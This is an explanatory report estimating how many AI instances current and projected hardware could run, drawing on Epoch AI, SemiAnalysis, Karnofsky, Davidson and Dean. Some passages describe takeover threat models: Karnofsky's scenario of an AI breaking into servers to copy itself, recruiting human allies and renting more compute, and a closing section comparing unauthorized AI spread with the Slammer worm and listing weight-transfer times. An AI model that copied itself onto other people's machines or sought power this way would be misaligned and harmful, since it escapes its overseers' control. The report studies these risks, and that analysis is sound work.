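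For longer inputs, Epoch AI gives only combined totals for the 48,000 GB200 and newer GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, so the estimates below use the average rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts power use at about 1.87 kilowatts per chip, including a share for the other processors, networking and cooling, so a rack of 72 chips needs about 135 kilowatts.

| Input (tokens) | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Instances per rack | Watts per instance |
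|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 11,000 | 12 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3,600 | 38 |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 300 | 450 |

The last two columns come from dividing one source's figures by the other's, and neither Epoch AI nor SemiAnalysis publishes them. The two lower rows are rougher estimates than the first because they combine the average output of both kinds of rack with the power of only the older kind.

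A human brain runs on about 20 watts. By this estimate, an instance with a short input uses less power than a brain, and one with a very long input uses more than 20 times as much. This comparison covers only power. An instance writes much faster than a person, but the number of tokens it writes is a poor measure of how much useful work it does.

A bacterium uses far less energy than an AI instance. An instance that needs 12 watts draws as much power as about 5 trillion *E. coli* cells dividing every 20 minutes. The joule that a GB200 rack uses to generate about three tokens, or two words, could build some 300 million bacteria.

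A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis provides a check on these estimates. It replays recorded sessions in which AI agents fix software, adding agents until the system can no longer maintain a target speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Nvidia reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a GB300 rack, which would be about 4,100 for the whole rack. It also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 16 watts each, counting only the power used by the chips and their memory. Together the two results imply 0.94 kilowatts per chip. That is half of SemiAnalysis's all-in figure for the GB200, so the full requirement is probably more than 30 watts per agent.

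The average input in these sessions was about 27,000 tokens, so the closest row of the table is the one with 3,600 instances and 38 watts. The agreement is good, but partly by luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs more arithmetic per token than Kimi K2.6, but the benchmark's agents pause while their tools run, and the system can reuse text it has already processed. The target speed is also unclear, because Nvidia gives 30 tokens per second for its result while Artificial Analysis lists 20 for the slowest tier.

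The power each instance uses depends heavily on the chip. On the same benchmark, Nvidia's older H200 ran 1.4 agents per chip, at about 385 watts per agent. Part of the gap between the H200 and the GB300 may come from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 test and Artificial Analysis configured the H200 test.

### Long tasks and reused text

Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the chips process the whole input from scratch, but agents work in many short turns. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that each turn's input consists of everything in the previous turn plus something new, such as the output of a tool. If the KV cache from the previous turn is still available, the chips can skip the text they have already processed.

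Caching greatly reduces how much input the chips must process. vLLM (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, describes a set of recorded coding sessions with a median of 43 turns. The median input was 142,000 tokens, the median output was 444, and more than 96 percent of the input was already in the cache. At that rate, the chips process fewer than 6,000 new input tokens for a typical request, instead of 142,000.

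The estimate of 300 instances for 128,000-token inputs is probably too low for long agent tasks, because prefill accounts for most of the arithmetic in it. If the whole input were already in the cache, memory would be the limit. A 128,000-token cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack would have room for about 2,900 alongside the weights. Bandwidth might run out sooner. At the 30 percent efficiency that Epoch AI measured, the chips could read about 1,000 caches of that size 35 times per second, though speculative decoding would raise the number. A rack could probably run between 300 and 2,900 agents with very long contexts, which works out to about 450 watts each at the low end and 50 watts each at the high end.

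Reuse works only if the cache is still there when the agent needs it. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, ran 196 coding sessions at once on B200 chips and found 73 percent of the input in the chips' own memory. The system fetched nearly 20 percent more from slower memory elsewhere in the server. On B300 chips, which have 50 percent more memory, the chips' own memory supplied 91 percent of the input even with 384 sessions. In another test, the software sent sessions to chips that did not hold their caches, so only 29 percent of the input could be reused, compared with a possible 96 percent, and the chips had to process the rest again.

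The size of the cache also depends on the model's design. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a record that grows with the text. A million tokens take up about 25 gigabytes in K3, compared with about 35 in Kimi K2.6, even though the K3 figure assumes twice as many bytes per number.

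Kimi K3 therefore needs relatively little memory for long texts, but it needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6. Quilici and colleagues consider Kimi K3 similar in size to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models. If the leading models are that large, a GB200 rack processing short inputs could probably run only about a third as many instances of them as it could of Kimi K2.6.

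### One set of weights, thousands of instances

If every AI instance needed its own weights, as every cell needs its own DNA, a GB200 rack would have room for only 26 instances of Kimi K2.6. At the efficiency Epoch AI measured, each would write only about 13 tokens per second, because the chips would have to move 13 terabytes to produce one token for each of the 26. Sharing one set of weights lets the rack run 11,000 instances, about 400 times as many, and makes each of them faster. Each instance's share of the weights is then about 45 megabytes, much less than the 280 megabytes of its own cache.

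Sharing works best when a single copy of the weights is spread over many chips. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a model with about 670 billion parameters. When 32 chips hold one copy between them, each reads only about 21 billion parameters per step. If an operator instead uses five groups of eight chips, each group needs its own copy, and together they read 3.35 trillion parameters to do the same work that one shared copy could do by reading 670 billion.

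Bacteria can each carry their own copy of the genome because it is small. At two bits per base pair, the DNA of *E. coli* holds about 1.2 megabytes, some 400,000 times less than the weights of Kimi K2.6. Each cell also has its own machinery, so it can survive when its neighbors die, whereas AI instances running on the same rack all stop if the rack loses power.

The closest biological parallel to a batch is the set of ribosomes in a single cell. An *E. coli* cell growing at a moderate speed has about 10,000 ribosomes working from the same DNA, each adding about 15 amino acids per second to its own protein. A GB200 rack can run about 11,000 instances from the same weights, each adding 35 tokens per second to its own text. The similar numbers are a coincidence, but the comparison suggests that an instance is more like a ribosome than a bacterium, and that the rack is like the whole cell. Ribosomes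 make the protein for a second cell, but instances produce only text, so a second rack has to come from a factory.

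## How many AI instances could run at once

To estimate how many AI copies could run at once, researchers divide the computing capacity available by the capacity that one copy needs:

number of copies = total capacity ÷ capacity per copy

Estimates of how many copies could run at once range from thousands to billions. Forecasts for future models vary the most, because nobody knows how much computing those models will need. The estimates also differ in how much hardware they include, from one company's chips to most of the world's, and in whether they count instances or *human-equivalent workers*. One human-equivalent worker is enough running AI to do as much work as one person, on tasks the AI can do. An instance that works quickly around the clock may equal several workers, while one that needs many attempts at each task may equal only a fraction of a worker.

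### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Anyone who has just trained a large AI model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, used this point to argue in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could overpower humanity by numbers alone, even if no copy were more capable than a person.

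Karnofsky supposed that an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely by computer would arrive around 2036. He adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated AI's computing needs by comparing it with biological systems. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

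That is about 320 million years of running time. Karnofsky describes it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The division gives a total running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same chips could run 320 million copies. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had 3.65 times as many chips, which could run about 1.2 billion copies.

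Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using Cotra's figure would reduce the result to 32 million copies for a year. His figure for training compute is about ten times what Cotra's central estimate made available for 2036, and far beyond present hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40 percent efficiency, they would need about five years to perform 10³⁰ operations.

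Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did the same calculation for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates on LessWrong, sets out his steps. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. He estimated that the model had about 500 billion parameters, each needing two operations per token, or 10¹² operations per token in total. The training chips could therefore generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

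Davidson expected the number of AI instances that could run at once to grow tenfold with each new generation of models. This is because a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, takes a hundred times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to run.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running it takes two per parameter for each token it generates. The computing used to train a model could therefore generate three tokens for every token in its training text, whatever the model's size. If two developers have the same training budget, the one that trains a smaller model on more text can run more copies.

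Forecasts for future models depend heavily on how running costs change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that better software would keep the cost per token flat as models improved. He predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents when companies first achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many AGIs could run on the chips used for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations around 2030, counting 13 tokens per second as one person. The estimate is about 7,800 if the compute needed to run a model rises in proportion to training compute, and 6.1 billion if it stays flat. This assumption accounts for a factor of about 9,000 between the two results. The rest of the gap arises because one calculation starts from GPT-3 and the other from GPT-4.

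A reader of the survey objected that the training chips are the wrong limit on how many instances could run. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other customer for cloud computing. *Counting AGIs* argues that rival companies and national security rules would largely confine a developer to its own chips. The reader replied that if two companies had such AI and bid against each other, the chips would run AGIs whichever company won.

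Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing the world's capacity by Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy gives about 64 million copies, assuming 40 percent efficiency.

Even if the calculation is right, hundreds of millions of copies would not necessarily do the work of hundreds of millions of people. A company that gained a million workers in a year would have to define their jobs, divide the work and check the results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining research could limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve. New medicines would still need clinical trials, and new machines would need prototypes and factories. Governments might also take over much of the hardware for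 military work, or try to sabotage a rival's, if they thought one country was about to gain a decisive lead.

Karnofsky also describes a scenario that starts with a single AI, so his conclusion does not depend entirely on a large starting population. The AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits human allies and earns money to rent more servers. In that case, the amount of computing capacity for rent matters more than the amount the developer used for training.

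### Dividing by the capacity of a brain

Some researchers use the human brain as the unit so they don't have to guess what a future AI will need. *Counting AGIs* cites a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, who thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought that software might be very hard to create.

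In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this figure to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 percent of them, about 480,000, to run models for users. At an assumed 5 to 30 percent of their advertised speed, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations per day:

10²⁵ operations per day ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 workers

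Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and the reader who criticized *Counting AGIs* thought 10¹⁴ operations per second more likely. With that figure, OpenAI could run about 1.2 million workers. The calculation also treats people as if they worked all day, as the chips do. Counting eight-hour workdays instead raises the original result to about 350,000.

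A more serious weakness is that current AI models don't use as much computing as a brain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. With 10¹⁵ operations per second, the capacity assumed for a brain, it could generate between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI uses an estimate that people think at roughly 8 tokens per second. Dividing the available computing by the brain's capacity therefore gives each AI worker enough to produce hundreds of times as many tokens as a person.

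The method makes more sense for a future AI that actually needs as much computing as a brain. Using Carlsmith's figure and the largest training runs that Epoch AI considered feasible, *Counting AGIs* calculates that the chips used for one run could support about 28,000 AGIs in 2025 and 22 million in 2030.

### Comparing tokens with a day's work

Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI replaced brains with text:

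workers = tokens the AI generates per day ÷ tokens that equal one person's workday

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. Dividing 10²⁵ operations per day by the operations GPT-5 needs per token gave roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion. Usage figures gave about 20 trillion, since ChatGPT sent some 4 billion messages a day, assumed to average 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added about a quarter to that total. Combined, the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. This figure is plausible because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion per day.

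Converting tokens into workers is much harder. One conversion uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at around 380 words per minute. A person thinking at that speed for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The other conversion drops that assumption and uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a job. METR, an organization that tests AI models on tasks of known length, recorded how GPT-5 performed on software tasks. For a task that takes a person an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million:

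19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million workers

Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Epoch AI describes the brain-based result as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of about 60. Assuming an eight-hour day for the brains as well lowers the ratio to 20.

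The estimate covers only tasks that AI can do. Seven million human-equivalent AI workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million people if those jobs included tasks the model could not do with any number of tokens.

The number of tokens in an hour's work is the least certain input. The table compares the figures authors have used. Those for typing, reading, Aschenbrenner and Davidson come from *Counting AGIs*.

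| Benchmark for one person | Tokens per hour | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 4,200 | 1.2 |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 6,000 | 1.7 |
| Reading | 19,000 | 5.3 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 8.4 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking together (Davidson) | 48,000 | 13 |
| GPT-5 on an hour-long software task, low figure | 100,000 | 28 |
| GPT-5 on an hour-long software task, high figure | 1,000,000 | 280 |

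The first five rows show how quickly people produce or take in words, while the last two show how much text an AI needs to do an hour's work. The last two are better for counting workers, though they are based on software tasks, which may not be typical. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a human translator's thinking time.

Two other figures fall within the range for software tasks. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic spent about $22 per hour on each of its automated AI researchers, which would buy at most about 900,000 output tokens at the company's prices. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 360,000 tokens per hour, or 57.6 million for a 160-hour month. It estimates that the world could support only 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026.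 One of its three methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers were paying AI companies, so that method measures demand more than chip capacity.

One AI instance can produce as much as several workers or less than one, depending on the benchmark. An instance that writes 35 tokens per second all day produces about 3 million tokens, which equals the workdays of 12 or 13 people by the thinking benchmark and between 0.4 and 4 people by the software benchmark. Producing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens per day would take about 6.3 million such instances. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers, but only by coincidence.

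OpenAI's hardware also grew after the estimate, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If workers increase in proportion to chips, the estimate rises from 7 million to about 11 million, and the interval becomes roughly 600,000 to 460 million. The same calculation for all 16 million H100-equivalents then in use worldwide gives about 100 million workers, or 230 million if every chip ran models instead of training them.

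These rescaled figures are only illustrations, because they assume that a given amount of hardware always does the same amount of work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported more agent work than a year earlier. Switching to larger models, or to models that write more before answering, would reduce the amount of agent work each unit supports.

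### Measuring the output of the chips

The estimates for OpenAI depend on guesses about GPT-5's size and usage. For models that anyone can download, researchers can measure output directly. As the previous section explained, Epoch AI used benchmark tests to estimate how many tokens per second a rack of Nvidia chips generates when it runs Kimi K2.6. It then multiplied the result by the number of racks, using 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300. Both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the totals include everything sold by the end of 2025:

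instances = racks × tokens per second per rack ÷ tokens per second per instance

Dividing Epoch AI's totals by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances.

| Input (tokens) | Output of all racks (tokens per second) | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The middle row is probably the best guide for agents, since coding agents' inputs averaged around 25,000 tokens in two sets of usage data that Epoch AI consulted. The bottom row is probably too low for agents that reuse their earlier text. At the previous section's upper estimate of 2,900 such agents per rack, the 48,000 racks could run about 140 million instead of 14 million.

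These totals include chips that Nvidia had sold but that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that customers had installed only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The totals also cover only Blackwell racks, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 60 percent would add instances, but probably fewer per unit of capacity, because older chips run large models less efficiently.

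The number of instances also depends on the model. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. If each rack can run only a third as many instances of a leading model, the estimate in the middle row falls from 170 million to about 57 million.

The measured output is a check on the estimate for OpenAI. The Blackwell racks equal about 8 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent generates around 2,500 tokens per second with short inputs, 750 with medium ones and 60 with long ones. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 460 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, which is reasonable for a company that ran a larger model, answered many short questions and kept spare capacity for busy periods.

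Far fewer instances were actually running. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion input and output tokens per second. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of these would be output, enough for 16 million instances. The ratio is a guess, and agents with long inputs would lower the number of instances.

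Epoch AI has since extended the calculation to chips not yet made. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started with forecasts of 2025 through 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. They used memory because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. They converted the total into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then used benchmark results to estimate how many agents those chips could run.

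Epoch AI estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for cheap models. Switching to a cheap model therefore raises the upper bound more than tenfold without adding chips. Li and Bye caution that delays in building data centers could keep some of the hardware out of use for longer.

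### Trading copies for speed

A fixed set of chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. On a fully loaded rack, doubling the number of instances halves the speed of each:

number of instances × speed of each ≈ total output

A GB200 rack that runs 11,000 instances with short inputs at 35 tokens per second each can run more at lower speeds until its memory is full. The rack has about 12.9 terabytes left after loading the weights, and each instance's KV cache takes up 280 megabytes, so the limit is about 46,000 instances. At that limit, each would write about 9 tokens per second, close to the speed of human thought.

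Speeding instances up lowers the rack's total output as well as their number, because fewer of them share each reading of the weights.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) works through both extremes for a hypothetical AI company in 2027. The company has 1,000 specialized chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Its model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

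To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the whole model onto every chip. After setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, each chip has 11 terabytes for KV caches, enough for 440 instances with an average of 20,000 tokens of text. The 1,000 chips can therefore run 440,000 instances. To generate one token for each of its 440 instances, a chip has to read the 5 terabytes of weights and the 11 terabytes of caches:

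720 terabytes per second ÷ 16 terabytes = 45 tokens per second

To make the copies run as fast as possible, the company spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten instances on those chips. The ten chips have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 terabytes per second and read only about 5.3 terabytes per step, so each instance writes about 1,350 tokens per second. However, the company can run only 1,000 instances in total this way.

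The fast arrangement runs each copy 30 times as fast but runs 1/440 as many copies, so total output drops from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The example assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay, so the real drop could be larger.

Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which a leading company automates its own AI research and reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In his summary, Dean predicts that the company could then run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. His more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 320 words per second. Dean assumes that humans think at 10 words per second, so the copies in the summary could generate as much text as 50 million people thinking at once, and those in the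 table as much as 19 million people.

These copies would use only 6 percent of the company's computing capacity. Dean does not expect the share to rise further, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. Running more researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments, so they would produce ideas faster than they could test them.

Dean's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. The timing of the AI capabilities is less certain. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median forecasts were somewhat later.

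In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier again. If the capabilities arrive in 2028 instead of 2027, a company could run more copies than Dean predicted, because it would have another year's worth of chips.

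Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar forecast with less detail. He expects the resources used to train what he calls powerful AI could run millions of instances at about 10 to 100 times human speed, based on the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats this prediction unchanged from a 2024 essay, and also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Amodei offers the 50 million figure as a thought experiment and does not derive it from hardware projections.

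In 2024 Amodei explained the speed by comparing how people and models handle text. *Counting AGIs* quotes his estimate that AI systems read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. The estimate doesn't account for any extra tokens an AI needs to do the same job. If an AI writes 50 times as fast as a person thinks but needs 30 times as many tokens for a task, it finishes less than twice as fast.

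One copy at 50 times human speed suits different work than 50 copies at human speed. A single fast copy will sooner finish a mathematical proof in which each step depends on the one before. Many slow copies can answer thousands of unrelated customer questions just as well as a fast one. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software an AI uses, may respond too slowly for a very fast copy to benefit from its speed. Dean expects companies to divide their capacity about evenly between speed and number of copies through 2027, then to favor speed as additional copies become less useful.

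### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different hardware and different years, so they are not competing answers to one question.

| Source | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Chips that train the first human-level AI, about 2036 | Copies running for a year | About 320 million |
| Davidson | Chips that trained GPT-4 | Instances at 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
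| Epoch AI, brain method | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Brains' worth of computing | 116,000 |
| Epoch AI, token method | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | World, early 2026 | AI workers | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI, measured output | Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 | Instances at 35 tokens per second | 14 million to 570 million |
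| Li and Bye | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | Agents on the most capable models | 33 million to 171 million |
| Dean | 6 percent of a leading company's capacity, late 2027 | Instances at about 32 to 50 times human speed | 600,000 to 1 million |
| Amodei | Chips that train powerful AI, about 2027 | Instances at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |

The amount of text each instance handles has one of the largest effects on how many can run. In Epoch AI's calculation, increasing the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the number of instances by a factor of 40. A chatbot answering a quick question and an agent working through a large software project each count as one instance, although the agent may use dozens of times as much capacity.

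The number of instances that a given set of hardware can run depends on how fast each one runs. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion tokens per second, enough for 170 million instances at 35 tokens per second. At the 430 tokens per second in Dean's table, the same chips could run at most 14 million instances, and probably fewer, because running each instance faster reduces total output.

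Counting workers instead of instances widens the range further. Over 24 hours, the same chips would generate the token equivalent of 2.2 billion people thinking for eight hours. If an AI needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, as at the low end of GPT-5's results on software tasks, the chips could do the work of 650 million people. That falls to 65 million if it needs a million tokens. GPT-5's token use is a reasonable guide because Kimi K2.6, the model used in the calculation, scores about as high on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

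## How fast copies can fill hardware that already exists

If Anyone Builds It claims that AI could fit centuries of population growth into minutes, which is about right for computers that already exist. A developer with a finished model could run it on nearly all its chips within minutes or hours. The number of copies would jump suddenly, then stop growing once the chips were full instead of continuing to double.

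### Why the jump is fast

Copies need no training of their own, and AI chips can switch between jobs. A rack that runs an older model or a research experiment in the morning can run a new model in the afternoon.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips had about as much computing capacity as 10,000 Nvidia racks. Suppose one rack starts with a new model, each rack that has the model copies it to one other rack at a time, and each round of copying, loading and startup takes five minutes. The number of racks running the model would double every five minutes, so all 10,000 would be running it after 14 rounds, or 70 minutes. Companies can copy models faster than this, as Moonshot's 20-second updates show, because many machines can send and receive at once. Sending the weights between data centers could take longer than the copying, as could saving a training run's progress before interrupting it.

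Yudkowsky and Soares infer that soon after AI becomes able to take over with a million instances, a million will be running. That depends on how much computing each instance needs. At the rate OpenAI's chips generated text in 2025, the hardware it had at the end of the year could have run about 23 million instances at 35 tokens per second each, so a million would have been available immediately. If a more capable model needed 100 times as much computing per token, the same chips could run only about 230,000. OpenAI's capacity was quadrupling every year, so it would have needed about another year to reach a million.

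The site estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. This is probably too low. To generate the 19 trillion tokens per day estimated for OpenAI in the previous section, each instance would have needed to write about 1,100 tokens per second, about 30 times the usual speed of commercial services.

When a company releases a new model, most of its instances replace instances of an older model. The new model's population may grow from one to millions in a day while the total number of AI instances barely changes.

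### How many more copies a developer could run

The size of the jump depends on how much capacity the copies already use:

jump = capacity the copies could use ÷ capacity they already use

Taking the base-2 logarithm of the jump gives the number of doublings before the hardware is full.

For a developer that uses only its own chips, the possible jump in running instances is small. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between running models and research, including training, in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had moved all its research computing to running models, it could have run about twice as many instances. In the logistic equation, this means its population was already at half its carrying capacity. It had room for one doubling, compared with about 41 for a single *E. coli* cell in a flask with a gram of glucose. Research took a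 larger share of OpenAI's computing in 2024, so the possible jump was larger then.

To grow further without waiting for new chips, a developer would need hardware that others are using. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of five leading developers in December 2025, including rented chips. The last two columns of the table compare those estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide.

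| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval | Share of world capacity | Doublings to fill world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 11% | 3.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7% | 3.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6% | 4.0 |
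| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 4% | 4.7 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes and do not publish the split.

If OpenAI had taken over every working AI chip in the world, its capacity would have grown about ninefold, or by 3.2 doublings. Between 1800 and 2022, the human population grew from about 1 billion to 8 billion, or by three doublings. The comparison with centuries of human growth is therefore reasonable for both the size and speed of the jump, but the jump can happen only once, because the next doubling would require as many new chips as the world already had.

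Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the working total. That share is uncertain partly because nobody knows how quickly buyers install new chips. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were working, and the five had about half of them. Epoch AI concluded that they probably used less than half.

The other chips were also in use. Some ran models from smaller developers or models that anyone can download. Others ran software that selects social media posts and advertisements, generates images, or supports work in biology and robotics. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, which rents computing to outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which also suggests that little capacity was unused.

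Developers can pay to take over other people's capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by its rival xAI. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting Colossus 1 would increase Anthropic's December capacity by about a quarter, or a third of one doubling, without changing the world total.

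As the largest developers take a greater share of the world's chips, they have less room to grow by taking the rest. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading companies that together use 20 percent of world capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Taking everyone else's chips would let them grow fivefold at the start, but by only a quarter after five years.

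### Worms, viruses and large models

AI copies that spread to other people's computers without permission would depend on hosts, as biological viruses do. Computer worms spread in much the same way, and researchers have measured how fast they spread.

The Slammer worm spread across the internet on January 25, 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft database software through a flaw that Microsoft had already released a patch for. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about as much data as a short paragraph of text. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected computer would become about 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes.

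The worm infected at least that many and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers describe its early growth as logistic, slowing as more of its attempts hit computers that were already infected or immune. After about three minutes, it also ran short of bandwidth because its copies competed for the same network connections. Many network operators began blocking the worm within an hour, too late to protect most of the vulnerable computers.

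An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 computers even though it took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long. The number of vulnerable computers set the limit, and faster doubling did not raise it, as with bacteria in a flask.

Large AI models are much harder to spread than computer worms, because the files are big and few computers can run them. The table compares how long different files take to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The file size for the 27-billion-parameter model is based on an assumed two bytes per parameter.

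| What is copied | Size | Transfer time | Computer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with its network headers | 404 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | Any computer with the flawed software |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 768 megabytes | 6 seconds | Cheap single-board computer |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | One data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory |
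| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | About eight such chips |

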